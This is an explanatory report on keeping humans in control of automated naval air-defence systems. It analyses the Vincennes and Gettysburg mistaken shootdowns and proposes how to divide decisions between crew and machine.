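# Keeping humans in the loop in naval command: how crews and automated systems carry out a commander's intent

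## What commanders, crews and machines do in a naval decision

Warships carry automated systems that track aircraft and vessels, recommend responses and, in some modes, fire without a further order. Fleet headquarters use other software to assemble reports and prepare plans. In its broad sense, "keeping humans in the loop" covers any arrangement of crew and machine that aims to make a ship do what its commander meant. Such arrangements sometimes fail. The US cruisers *Vincennes* (in 1988) and *Gettysburg* (in 2024) each shot down an aircraft that posed no threat. Both ships carried Aegis, the US Navy combat system that links radar, computers, displays and weapons on cruisers and destroyers.

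Most of the work happens in the combat information center (CIC), where the crew assembles the tactical picture and directs the ship's weapons. Before radar, a captain could judge events from the bridge. Radar and sonar then brought in more information than anyone could plot there in time. The US Navy moved this work to a separate room during the Second World War, according to *Mission Command at Sea and Command by Veto*, an article explaining naval command to Australian Army readers. According to *Division Officer Training*, a US Navy course, the room's main mission is to collect, process, display and evaluate tactical information and pass it on quickly.

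### One unknown aircraft

*Multi-Agent Simulation of Human Behavior in Naval Air Defense* (Calfee and Rowe, 2004) models the team that runs air defence for a carrier group from an Aegis cruiser. Its eleven members work in three phases: detecting and reporting a contact, classifying it, and responding. Suppose an aircraft appears on radar at 500 knots, heading for the ship, and nobody aboard knows whose it is.

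The ship's SPY-1 radar detects and follows hundreds of objects automatically. The software keeps a track for each one, which is a continuing record with a number, position, course and identity label. One operator controls the radar. Another watches the receivers that pick up emissions from other radars, which help identify aircraft because fighters, patrol aircraft and airliners carry different sets. A third manages the data links through which friendly ships and aircraft share their tracks. A new track is normally labelled "unknown" because the crew has little information about it yet.

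The identification supervisor now sends an Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) challenge, which queries the aircraft's transponder. A correct reply helps a great deal, but silence is ambiguous because a friendly aircraft's transponder may be broken. The supervisor enters the result in the track database, where the rest of the team sees it, and calls the aircraft by radio when told to. The anti-air warfare coordinator runs the whole identification process and can send friendly fighters to inspect the aircraft, but needs the tactical action officer's permission to order an engagement.

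In *Air Threat Assessment*, Liebhaber and Feher summarised studies of how US Navy personnel assess air threats. The participants had spent an average of three and a half years at sea in Aegis air-defence roles. The studies identified 18 cues, of which a participant typically used between 6 and 13. The six most important were, in order, where the aircraft came from, its IFF response, intelligence reports, altitude, closeness to an airlane and radar emissions. Participants first formed a hypothesis about the type of aircraft and then checked the cues against it. When a cue did not fit, they kept the hypothesis, and in about 36% of such cases they offered an explanation for the conflicting cue. Liebhaber and Feher found no evidence that anyone switched to a different hypothesis, so a wrong first guess could last a long time.

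The tactical action officer (TAO) leads the watch in the combat information center (CIC), makes the final decision on how to classify a contact, and decides whether to release weapons. Besides firing, Dennehy's account of display software for anti-air warfare lists sending an aircraft to investigate, raising the ship's readiness and giving warnings. In one setting of Calfee and Rowe's simulation, the team queries an aircraft at 30 nautical miles and warns it at 20. An aircraft flying toward the ship at 500 knots covers the ten miles between those ranges in 72 seconds and is overhead 144 seconds later.

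If the pilot answers and turns away, or if the aircraft's height and route fit an airliner's, the TAO leaves it alone, and the team keeps the track and re-examines it at intervals. If the evidence points to an attack, the TAO orders an engagement, the missile systems supervisor fires, and the crew checks whether the missile hit. The captain listens throughout and can interrupt, but may say nothing, having already told the TAO what to achieve and which decisions the TAO could take alone.

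### Intent, mission command and command by negation

Commander's intent is a short statement of an operation's purpose, method and desired end state, which guides subordinates when orders no longer fit events. The U.S. Navy doctrine publication *Naval Command and Control* (1995) treats intent as a form of control the commander exercises in advance. A captain whose main aim is to keep a strait open to civil traffic will expect the crew to be more patient with a silent aircraft than would a captain protecting a carrier from an attack already under way. The tactical action officer (TAO) needs to know which aim the captain has, because no list of orders covers every silent aircraft.

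Mission command builds on this. The superior states the aim and limits, and the subordinate chooses how to achieve the aim. Sailing navies had to work this way. Arthur Phillip took a fleet to Australia in 1788 with instructions to found a colony at Botany Bay, judged on arrival that Sydney Cove was better, and put the colony there. His superiors in London could not have objected in time. Submarine captains, who often cannot communicate without revealing their position, still work in much the same way.

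Command by negation, which Australians call command by veto, is a naval practice in which a subordinate acts within delegated authority unless the superior objects. It spread after aircraft and guided weapons made engagements too fast, and periods of alert too long, for one captain to make every decision. As *Mission Command at Sea and Command by Veto* describes it, the subordinate normally carries out a defined set of pre-planned responses, most of them defensive or procedural, while the captain is in the room or on the communications circuit. The captain adjusts the delegated authority to suit the activity, the threat and the ship's readiness. A warfare officer might answer a foreign warship's challenge and tell the captain immediately afterwards, but the captain keeps the authority to launch cruise missiles at targets ashore.

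US joint doctrine treats this approach as equivalent to mission command because both let subordinates execute operations independently. *Mission Command and the United States Navy* (Schaub, 2017), written by an Army major at the Naval War College, argues that this comparison rests on one shared feature and leaves out others, such as how each approach copes with uncertainty. The Australian account gives this objection some support. A correction would have taken years to reach Phillip, who chose his own method, while a TAO usually works through prepared responses within earshot of the person who can stop them.

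An automatic mode with a human veto works much like command by negation. Someone defines the permitted responses beforehand, the machine carries them out when the conditions arise, and the supervisor's silence counts as consent. Command by negation also relies on a tactical understanding that the captain and the delegate share. A tactical action officer (TAO) who notices that a case is not what the captain had in mind can hesitate or ask. An automatic mode applies its parameters to any case that meets them, so the supervisor has to notice the odd case before the machine acts.

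### In, on and out of the loop

The decision loop is the cycle of sensing, interpreting, deciding, acting and observing the result. Three phrases describe how much control a person has over a machine's actions in this loop. With a human in the loop, the machine cannot act until a person approves. With a human on the loop, the machine acts unless a supervisor stops it. With a human out of the loop, the machine acts and no one can intervene.

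A single ship can use more than one of these arrangements. On Australia's Hobart-class destroyers, which carry Aegis, a crew member programs the system in advance to fire, or to recommend firing, when a threat meets certain parameters. In one arrangement, the system responds as programmed unless someone watching intervenes. In the other, a person must physically act at set points before a missile can launch.

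Whether a person is in, on or out of the loop depends on how much time they have to act as well as on how the system is designed. Calfee and Rowe describe Auto-Special, an Aegis setting for fast anti-ship missiles detected very close to the ship. In this setting, the ship automatically engages any contact that meets specifications people have entered, using surface-to-air missiles. A supervisor who can veto an engagement but has only a second or two to do so is effectively out of the loop, even if the system was designed to keep them on it. The labels also don't establish whether a crew has met legal requirements for human judgment, because a person can approve a shot without understanding it.

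### Four functions and ten levels

Phrases like "in the loop" describe who has authority over an action, but not what the machine did beforehand. In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) separated four functions that designers can automate: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. They described the degree of automation with a ten-level scale adapted from earlier work by Sheridan and Verplank.

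| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
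| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its own rules call for it |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person |

Level 5 corresponds to a human in the loop and level 6 to a human on the loop. At levels 1 to 4 the computer does not act, and from level 7 upwards the human learns of the action too late to veto it.

Naval systems provide examples of automation in all four functions. The SPY-1 radar gathers information by detecting and tracking automatically. For analysis, Liebhaber and Feher report on a rule-based algorithm that computes a threat rating for each aircraft. Its ratings correlated at 0.71 with those of 17 experienced air-defence personnel, within the range over which the experts differed among themselves. That is a respectable result, but an algorithm that copies experts' reasoning may also copy their mistakes. Aegis automates part of the choice when the crew sets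 it to recommend firing, and it automates the action when Auto-Special launches a missile.

A ship can therefore rate near the top of the scale for gathering information and near the bottom for firing, and a single rating for the whole ship would not show the difference. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo applied the model to military command systems with several uncrewed vehicles. They recommended high automation for gathering and analysing information, and treated decisions as a separate case.

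### People as working parts of the loop

A person's job in a naval engagement is more than to approve or veto the attack at the end. *Mapping Artificial Intelligence to the Naval Tactical Kill Chain*, by Johnson, Green and colleagues, divides an engagement into 28 functions, from initial detection to evaluation of the result, and groups them under observing, orienting, deciding and acting. The order to attack is number 22. The functions overlap and recur, so they do not follow a strict sequence, but a person who is involved only at number 22 is approving the product of many earlier steps.

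People take part in those steps too. The identification supervisor enters IFF results, and a wrong entry looks the same as a correct one on every other console. The combat systems coordinator switches automatic modes on and off and receives reports of failing equipment. Without those reports, the team would go on trusting a degraded sensor. The U.S. Navy's *Navy Enlisted Occupational Standard for Operations Specialist (OS)* (2026) assigns operations specialists the duty of keeping up the CIC's displays.

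A change in settings can change how an aircraft is classified, even if the aircraft does nothing different. Calfee and Rowe modelled classification as a weighted sum of course, speed, altitude, emissions, origin and IFF mode, and compared the total with thresholds that varied with the threat level. A total of 470 made an aircraft neutral at threat level white, suspect at yellow and hostile at red. The weights varied too, so the same aircraft would not necessarily keep the same total. Whoever sets the threat level therefore partly determines how later aircraft are classified.

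The crew's condition matters as well. In Calfee and Rowe's simulation, varying the senior TAO's fatigue from one extreme to the other changed the error rate by an average of 67%, while varying the state of the radar changed it by 15%. The simulation's assumptions about fatigue came largely from interviews, so these figures reflect what experienced people believe about tired crews more than measurements at sea, though nine air-defence experts who reviewed the results found the fatigue effects fairly realistic.

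An aircraft's intent can also be ambiguous. A silent aircraft may have a broken transponder, a pilot on the wrong frequency or orders to attack, and the radar return can be identical in all three cases. Calfee and Rowe considered full automation of air defence dangerous because geography, environment and tactics vary so widely. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examined a related difficulty in industrial plants, where operators must take over from automated systems when conditions become abnormal. On a warship, those conditions are also likely to leave the least time to act.

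The crew also supplies the purpose. Sensors don't show whether the ship is there to reassure an ally or to protect a convoy, and the right response to the same track may differ between the two. More generally, the U.S. Navy described the commander in its 1995 doctrine as "an integral part" of the command and control system rather than merely its user.

### Two kinds of friction

The same doctrine borrows the word friction from the Prussian war theorist Carl von Clausewitz, who called it "the force that makes the apparently easy so difficult". The enemy, the weather, poor equipment, weak leadership and chance can all cause it. For automated systems, friction has the narrower meaning of delay, distortion or misunderstanding between what a commander wants and what a system does.

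Much of the friction in a ship's combat information centre (CIC) does only harm. Liebhaber and Feher described a typical CIC of the time as having more than 20 consoles and up to eight interface formats, with crews copying critical data by hand onto a whiteboard or notepad. A Navy research programme on decisions under stress found that crews forgot track numbers, confused one contact with another and held on to a first assessment after new information had arrived. Two officers can then agree on an order while thinking of different aircraft. Designers can try to remove as much of this kind of friction as possible.

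Some delay is useful because it gives somebody a chance to discover a mistake. A radio query, a fighter sent to look, and a TAO's habit of announcing an intention before acting on it all slow the ship's response, and an approaching aircraft gets closer in the meantime. In Calfee and Rowe's model, a cautious decision-maker takes up to 30 seconds and an aggressive one up to 10. Twenty extra seconds bring an aircraft at 500 knots about 2.8 nautical miles closer, which may be acceptable at 30 miles and reckless at 5. The delay does little good if the crew learns almost nothing from it, as when the query goes out on a frequency the pilot cannot hear.

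## Two mistaken shootdowns, in 1988 and 2024

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus A300 on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, killing all 290 people aboard. On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired at two F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the US aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman*, which the cruiser was there to protect. The first jet's crew of two ejected just before a missile struck it, and a second missile narrowly missed the other jet. In each case the captain decided to fire, so both ships had a human in the loop.

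The *Vincennes* case is the better documented. Aegis recorded the ship's radar and transponder data and many of the operators' button presses on magnetic tape, so investigators could compare these records with what the crew remembered. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) contains the findings of the inquiry, which Rear Admiral William Fogarty led. It also includes comments that General George Crist, head of US Central Command, and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, added before the Secretary of Defense approved it. The Navy blacked out large parts of the *Gettysburg* investigation before releasing it in December 2025, so less is public about what that ship's sensors recorded.

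### USS *Vincennes* and Iran Air 655

When the airliner took off, *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats, some of which had earlier fired toward the cruiser's helicopter. At 06:50 a round jammed in one of the ship's two guns. The ship turned hard at 30 knots to keep the other gun on the boats, and the turn threw books and loose equipment off the desks in the combat information center. Intelligence reports had warned of an Iranian attack over the American holiday weekend. Iran had also just moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, a shared military and civil airfield. Flight 655 took off from there 27 minutes late.

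The table below gives times in UTC and distances in nautical miles.

| Time | What the ship's system recorded | What the crew reported or believed |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | Aircraft over the Bandar Abbas runway, 47 miles away, at 900 feet; civil transponder code | Some hear, or later think they heard, a report of F-14s |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet; civil code only | The identification supervisor announces a military code and a possible F-14 |
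| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The captain's air-warfare adviser reports an F-14 and an intention to fire at 20 miles; one officer suggests an airliner |
| 06:52 | 22 miles, 9,200 feet | Some operators later remember a descent starting about now; the captain holds fire at 20 miles |
| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | Late in this minute, the captain starts to receive reports of a descent |
| 06:54:05 | Just under 12 miles, above 12,300 feet | The captain turns the firing key, believing that an F-14 is diving toward the ship |
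| 06:54:22 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet | The first missile leaves the ship |
| 06:54:43 | 8 miles, 13,500 feet | The missiles hit; the ship later reports shooting down an F-14 |

Every height in the middle column is greater than the one above it.

The crew believed the aircraft was an F-14 largely because of one transponder reading. Airliners reply to IFF challenges in Mode III, which military aircraft also use. Mode II is for military aircraft, and the crew knew from intelligence that Iranian F-14s had been replying with Mode II code 1100. The identification supervisor used a separate IFF unit with a "range gate", a setting for the distance from which the unit accepts replies. When he selected the airliner on his screen, the gate was over Bandar Abbas. He had to move the gate by hand to follow the aircraft, but he left it in place for almost 90 seconds. During that time the airliner flew toward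 the ship while the unit still accepted replies from the airfield.

Atmospheric conditions that morning carried radio signals unusually far. Fogarty concluded that a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas could have sent the Mode II reply, although nobody could confirm the source. The separate unit's readings did not always enter the ship's main track record. For this aircraft, the main record contained only Mode III code 6760, which the airliner was transmitting, but at least one operator later remembered also seeing the military code on his main console.

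Crowe did not think this mistake was critical, because an attacker could reply in Mode III or not at all. Without the F-14 report, the aircraft would also have kept its first label, "unidentified assumed hostile". That label came from a standing task force instruction to treat every track originating in Iran as "unknown assumed enemy", so the airliner was labeled hostile before anyone had examined it. Crist ordered the instruction corrected after the shootdown.

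Some evidence suggested that the aircraft was not a threat, but it did not prevent the shootdown. The identification supervisor checked the airline schedule but did not find the flight. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a Navy history of the incident, attributes this partly to the darkness of the CIC, a difference in time zones and the flight's late departure. The officer who suggested that the aircraft was an airliner spoke directly to the captain, William Rogers, who raised a hand to acknowledge him. About 18 miles away, the frigate USS *Sides* was tracking the same aircraft. The frigate's captain, David Carlson, had heard the F-14 report but still judged the aircraft harmless. According to Cox, Carlson did not pass on his assessment because he assumed that an Aegis ship had better information than he did.

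The aircraft also did not answer *Vincennes*'s repeated radio warnings on the military and civil distress frequencies. But some of the military ones addressed an "Iranian F-14". The civil ones described the aircraft by its course, speed and position, and Fogarty judged that this did not make clear which aircraft the ship meant. He also thought the pilot, busy with the climb and air traffic control, was probably not listening to the distress frequency. US ships in the Gulf had a single radio for the civil band, and retuning it could take an hour, so *Vincennes* could not quickly reach the controllers who were talking to the pilot. The crew nevertheless took the silence as a sign of hostile intent.

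### The false reports of a descent

Crowe called the misreading of altitude "by far the most puzzling mistake". Its main source was the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who updated the ship's senior watch over their shared voice circuit. He testified that he spoke in every gap in the talk so that people absorbed in the gunfight would not forget the aircraft. By the end he was shouting. The ranges and altitudes reported on the circuit were correct until the aircraft was about 15 miles away, when the reports began to describe a descent. Investigators put the first report of a descent 20 to 30 seconds before the decision to fire.

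The captain's air-warfare adviser passed on the report that the aircraft was descending as fact. A text display on his console would have shown it climbing, but he did not check it. He told investigators that he "had no reason to doubt" colleagues he knew to be reliable.

The timing of the reported descent is also uncertain. The coordinator remembered reporting a descent at 11 miles, at 9, and possibly at 10. The ship's recording shows that the aircraft was still more than 11 miles away when the captain turned the key, so those reports would have come too late to influence him. Other people remembered a descent starting at 20 miles or more.

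Fogarty suggested that the coordinator might have called out only the range, which listeners took for altitude, or might have confused the two numbers on his own display. According to Crist's comments, the reports had the aircraft losing 1,000 feet per mile. This fits Fogarty's suggestion, because a range counting down from 11 to 10 to 9 would sound like that to someone expecting thousands of feet. Navy medical specialists thought instead that stress had led the coordinator to distort what he saw to match the attack he expected, which they called "scenario fulfillment". Crowe wrote that the investigation had not satisfactorily reconciled the reports with the data.

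Cox blames a change of track number. In this account, Rogers asked for an update on track 4474, the number *Vincennes* had first given the airliner, and was told that 4474 was descending at 450 knots. This was true, but the airliner's number had changed to 4131, the one *Sides* was using, and 4474 now belonged to a US Navy jet descending over the Gulf of Oman toward its carrier.

The chronology in the 1988 report supports part of this. *Vincennes* shared the airliner's track with other ships as 4474 at 06:47, and *Sides* shared it as 4131 a minute later. At 06:51 the British destroyer HMS *Manchester* transmitted 4474 as the track number of a friendly strike aircraft at least 100 miles to the south-east. At 06:52 someone aboard *Vincennes* selected 4474 for five seconds, which would have brought up an aircraft 110 miles away, at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. That speed is suggestive because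 *Vincennes* later reported that its target had been flying at 445 knots, whereas the airliner's recorded speed never rose much above 385.

The rest of Cox's account goes beyond the chronology, which records neither such a question from Rogers nor a descent by the distant jet. Fogarty did conclude that no track "crossover" had occurred, but he meant only that two aircraft had never carried the number 4131 at the same time. Someone could still have asked about the wrong number. The tapes cannot settle this, because engineers could not extract from them what Rogers, his adviser or the tactical action officer had selected on their consoles. The reused number may well have led the crew to report a wrong speed, and perhaps a wrong altitude too. It does not easily explain why the coordinator, who remembered the change to 4131, kept reporting a descent. Crowe's view that the error remained unexplained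 still fits the 1988 evidence best.

The senior officers also disagreed about how much the reports mattered. Crowe doubted that this one piece of information had been decisive, since even an aircraft at 13,000 feet was low enough to attack within the next nine miles. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's own combat system for his tactical information.

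Whichever explanation is right, the altitude was hard to see. The four large screens that the captain and his senior officers used could show a track's identity, course and speed, but its current altitude appeared only in the text displays on individual consoles. One large screen showed the 20-mile-wide airway as a single line. Rogers had seen airliners keep to the centre of the airway, so he found it suspicious that this aircraft was three or four miles from the centre, although it was well inside the airway.

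Crowe and Frank Carlucci, the Secretary of Defense, visited a mock-up of the Aegis displays. Crowe thought afterward that the captain needed "some way of separating crucial information from other data". He recommended further work on the human engineering of the displays, with vital data on the large screen so that officers did not have to look back and forth. He also asked the Navy to examine showing the word "ascending" or "descending" on that screen. Fogarty recommended considering an altitude option for the large screens and a mode that would make the range gate follow the selected track. The shootdown prompted years of Navy research on displays.

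### USS *Gettysburg* and the Super Hornets

The crew of *Vincennes* misread equipment that was working properly, while some of the equipment on *Gettysburg* had failed. The table uses the times in Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), where 11:25 p.m. on 21 December is in Zulu time (UTC), when it was already 22 December in the Red Sea.

| Time | Equipment and aircraft | What the crew did or believed |
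|---|---|---|
| Preceding weeks | Link 16 drops out repeatedly; IFF has intermittent faults | The crew does not properly report the faults up the chain of command |
| About 5 p.m. | *Truman*'s aircraft leave to strike Houthi targets in Yemen | *Gettysburg* has taken no part in planning the mission |
| About 6 to 9 p.m. | Link 16 is down | |
| Later that night | The Houthis respond sooner than expected; strike jets take on air-defence duty | The captain is surprised by the change and raises his concern with superiors |
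| Before 11:25 p.m. | Super Hornets return to the carrier | Observers on *Gettysburg* believe all friendly aircraft have landed; the crew labels two jets "unknown" |
| 11:25 to 11:26 p.m. | Both jets are friendly | The crew takes a jet for an anti-ship cruise missile; the ship fires two missiles |
| From 11:25 p.m. | Someone calls "Stop shooting at us" on a voice circuit | For almost five minutes, the battle watch captain gives no order to cease fire |

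US ships and fighters exchange positions and identities over Link 16, a radio data network. Link 16 and identification friend or foe (IFF) give a ship two largely separate ways to recognise a friendly jet. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, which quotes the investigation at length, describes trouble with both. Link 16 was "noticeably degraded" in the weeks and hours before the engagement. The IFF faults included out-of-date returns, military Mode 5 replies that did not appear on the display, and replies that the system did not match with tracks from a network that pools radar data between ships.

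Several members of the crew told investigators that IFF failed often, but the watch team on duty that night did not know it was not working. An operator who believes IFF is working will take a missing reply as evidence about the aircraft, when the fault may be in the ship. A stray military code had made an airliner look like a fighter in 1988, whereas in 2024 a fighter looked possibly hostile because its friendly code was missing. The investigators described an "expectation and false belief" that both systems were working, and Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that they faulted people throughout the chain of command for relying too heavily on the ship's technology. This is a form of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, or lack of output, without enough checking.

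Other sources of information were poor. The ship had reduced its radar coverage while its helicopter landed, and restored it only shortly before firing. The E-2D, the airborne early-warning aircraft overhead, also had radar problems. The carrier air wing had prepared a brief on air defence, but the air and missile defence commander had not fully approved it and not every unit had received it.

The crew had also had little practice with the other ships. *Gettysburg* operated with the strike group on seven of the 45 days before the shootdown, although as the group's air-defence command it needed to know how the carrier's jets normally returned to the ship. A strike group official told investigators that the group had worked through a list of joint exercises with no chance to discover what did not work and try another way. The official would have liked a group sail "longer than two days".

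The crew of the first Super Hornet watched the missile rise from the cruiser and at first assumed it was meant for a drone. Then it turned toward them, and they ejected. The second crew saw the explosion and the next missile coming, and lit their afterburners. The missile's motor burned out, and it passed one or two plane lengths behind them and fell into the sea. *Gettysburg* had also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it.

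At 11:25 p.m. the strike group's lawyer noticed friendly markings on what the system had shown as a cruise missile. Word of possible friendly fire spread among the staff, but for almost five minutes the battle watch captain, the officer running the watch, did not cancel the engagement or order the ship to hold or cease fire. The War Zone adds that people ignored, or did not hear, other calls to stop. The staff had reason to object, but they stayed silent, and under command by negation that left the ship free to fire. The ship fired both missiles within about a minute, so only an almost immediate order could have protected the second jet. Had the ship kept firing, the group would have taken almost five minutes to order it to stop.

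After the shootdown the Navy found that the IFF problem extended beyond cruisers. By December 2025 it had spent more than $55 million correcting faults in the Aegis weapon system, and officials told reporters that software work was continuing. The Navy had also started 15 initiatives in its combat training organisation. It set up an Office of Warfighting Advantage to bring lessons from mishaps into training, but a senior official told reporters he could not say with full confidence that the Navy had addressed everything that might happen. US forces still fire on their own aircraft by mistake. On 4 December 2026 an F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz after what US Central Command described as "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", according to CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026).

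### Where the links broke

The next table breaks each case into the steps between the aircraft and the decision to fire or stop.

| Link | *Vincennes*, 1988 | *Gettysburg*, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Radar and the main IFF record were correct; a separate IFF unit picked up a military code, probably from the airfield | IFF and Link 16 were faulty; the ship's radar coverage was reduced for a time; the early-warning aircraft had radar trouble |
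| Labelling | A standing rule made the aircraft an assumed enemy; an operator then attached the military code to it | The crew labelled friendly jets "unknown" and took one for a cruise missile |
| Display | The large screens lacked altitude; the range gate did not follow the aircraft | Out-of-date or missing IFF replies; the watch team did not know of the fault |
| Communication | A crowded voice circuit; *Sides* kept its assessment to itself; the pilot probably never heard the warnings | Fault reports did not travel up the chain; not every unit had the air-defence brief; some messages got no acknowledgement |
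| Review | The adviser did not check the reported descent; nobody followed up the suggestion of an airliner | Crew members missed warning signs or did not voice concerns |
| Stopping | The task force commander agreed to the engagement without live data to check it | No cease-fire order for almost five minutes; other calls to stop had no effect |

"Human error" describes something in almost every row, but it is a poor explanation by itself. The supervisor made a mistake when he left the range gate over the airfield, and the designers made one when they gave him a gate that didn't move with the aircraft. Crowe was right that Aegis "performed as designed", but he and Fogarty also recommended changes to the design. On *Gettysburg*, better training alone would not have fixed the software.

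The equipment does not explain everything either. Carlson on *Sides* had less capable equipment and had heard the same F-14 report, yet he judged the aircraft correctly. His task was easier because the aircraft was not heading for his ship and he was not in a gunfight, but his case shows that a person could reject the F-14 label. The IFF fault in 2024 also affected other kinds of ship, so it alone cannot explain what *Gettysburg* did. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's official summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the shootdown to too little integrated training, a lack of cohesion across the strike group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser. Forceful backup is the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when a colleague or superior is going wrong. The summary does not mention the faulty equipment, on which the Navy had by then spent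 $55 million.

The two captains received opposite verdicts. Fogarty concluded that Rogers had acted prudently, given the information he had and used, the short time, and his belief that an attack was under way. Rogers decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after first learning of the aircraft. For most of that time he was directing the fight against the boats, which he considered the more immediate danger. Crowe added that a captain cannot double-check every report in battle and must rely on the team. The rules of engagement did not require Rogers to wait for the first shot, and the Iraqi attack on the frigate *Stark* the year before had shown how dangerous waiting could be. Fogarty found no negligent or culpable conduct by anyone in the Navy.

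Cox reports that some naval officers were less forgiving and thought Rogers had created his own predicament by chasing the gunboats, a pursuit that took *Vincennes* into Iranian territorial waters. Fogarty records this entry in his report but judges Rogers by what happened in the minutes after the aircraft appeared.

The *Gettysburg* investigators held the captain, Justin Hodges, responsible. Breaking Defense, Task & Purpose and The Washington Times (2025) quote them as calling the decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", while The War Zone has "neither responsible nor prudent". They cited his low situational awareness, the CIC team's inability to help him regain it, and several pieces of information that pointed to friendly aircraft. They also found that he had been in a position to understand and reduce two known weaknesses, the faulty equipment and the crew's lack of proficiency.

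They did not blame him alone, adding that action "at multiple levels" could have prevented the shootdown. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he himself had failed to assess the risk building in the strike group. Hodges left the ship in January 2025. Air Force Times says the Navy relieved him, but The Washington Times notes that he had completed a standard two-year tour and that the redacted report does not say whether he was fired for cause. The Navy says it took action against those involved but has not published the details.

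The two inquiries also applied different tests. Fogarty asked whether the decision was sensible given what Rogers had heard and believed. The later investigators measured Hodges's decision against the "totality of information available" to him, including what he had not taken in. Rogers might have failed this harder test, because the correct altitude and the civil transponder code were in his ship's system when he turned the firing key.

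## Dividing the work between crew and machine

The captains of *Vincennes* and *Gettysburg* both had to approve their ships' shots, and they approved shots at the wrong targets. Requiring approval did not settle who should check the altitude, who should label the track or how long the captain would have to think. Designers and commanders have to settle these questions for each decision.

### A procedure for each decision

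Designers can start by listing the decisions a crew makes, from labelling a new track to ceasing fire. For each decision, they record the information it requires, the time available, the consequences of each kind of error, and whether the crew can undo the action.

The entry for information should separate the data in the combat system from what only people know. Software that reads only radar and data links would have missed the spoken call to stop shooting during *Gettysburg*'s engagement. The entry for cost has to cover the consequences of waiting as well as of acting. Chalmers (1998) described this dilemma in *Results of an Investigation of Concepts for Developing Computer-Based Decision Support*, a study for Canada's Halifax-class frigates.

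Designers then choose one of four arrangements. Three correspond to levels on the ten-level scale: advice only (levels 2 to 4), action on approval (level 5) and action unless vetoed (level 6). Under the fourth, automatic action within limits, the software acts at once, but only in places, periods and circumstances that a person has set beforehand.

An automated system should wait for approval before taking an action the crew cannot undo, whenever a person has time to check it. If the crew can easily undo the action, the system can act on its own or act unless someone vetoes it, which leaves the crew more attention for harder matters. Irreversible actions that leave no time for a check are more difficult, because an approval step would only add delay. For these, the commander has to either decide in advance, by setting the system's limits, or accept a greater risk that the ship is hit.

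The table applies the procedure to a ship facing an unknown contact. The entries are examples, and those for a real ship would depend on its mission and rules of engagement.

| Decision | Information needed | Time | Cost of each error | Can the crew undo it? | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label a new track | IFF reply, emissions, height, route | Minutes | A false "hostile" biases later decisions; a false "friendly" hides an attacker | Yes, if someone looks again | Advice only |
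| Send a standard radio warning | Position, course, the pilot's likely frequency | A minute or two | A needless call costs little; a missing one loses a chance to identify the pilot | Largely, with a second call | Action unless vetoed |
| Fire at an aircraft | All of the above, and the purpose of the mission | Two or three minutes at an airliner's speed | Deaths of people who posed no threat; a hit on the ship | No | Action on approval |
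| Fire at a missile close to the ship | Speed, height, heading, positions of friendly aircraft | Seconds | The same | No | Automatic within limits |

The last two rows depend on someone correctly distinguishing an aircraft from a missile. *Gettysburg*'s crew mistook a friendly jet for a cruise missile, and an automatic mode using the same identification would have fired too. The limits therefore need to include something besides the identification, such as the area where friendly jets return to the carrier. Ceasing fire needs its own row because a ship can usually resume an engagement after stopping, but it can't undo shooting down an aircraft.

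The division of work can also differ between the stages of a single decision. In *Designing by Degree*, van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2026) studied how a crew might supervise several uncrewed boats. They showed two naval experts one design in which the software proposed tasks and another in which it pursued goals by itself. Neither design was better in every situation, so the researchers combined them and showed the result to two more experts, who also preferred different levels of automation at different stages. In the combined design, software does most of the work of gathering and interpreting information, but safety-critical actions must be "human-approved".

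That label is misleading, because the software also acts if a visible countdown runs out without a veto. An operator who is busy elsewhere therefore approves the action by doing nothing. Before a mission, a commander can lock critical tasks to this mode so that nobody can switch them to autonomous execution, but the lock, as described, does not remove the countdown. Designers should write down what happens for every decision if nobody responds.

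### How much time is left for judgement

Whether approval is realistic depends on a short calculation:

*Time for judgement = (distance now − distance at the last safe decision point) ÷ closing speed − system and communication delays*

This report defines the last safe decision point as the distance at which the ship must begin to act for the action to work. Navies already think this way. De Greef and Arciszewski, in *Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control*, note that the time left usually translates into range from the ship. Their example is an "identification safety range", by which the crew should have identified a track.

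Iran Air 655 approached *Vincennes* at 5 to 6 nautical miles a minute. The captain's adviser reported it as an F-14 when it was 29 miles away. The ship fired its first missile when the airliner was 10 miles away and hit it at 8 miles, so 10 miles can serve as the last safe point for this example. The airliner took between 190 and 228 seconds to cover the 19 miles between the report and that point. About 17 seconds passed between the captain's turning the key and the launch. Subtracting those and an assumed 15 seconds for reports to reach the captain leaves between 158 and 196 seconds for judgement.

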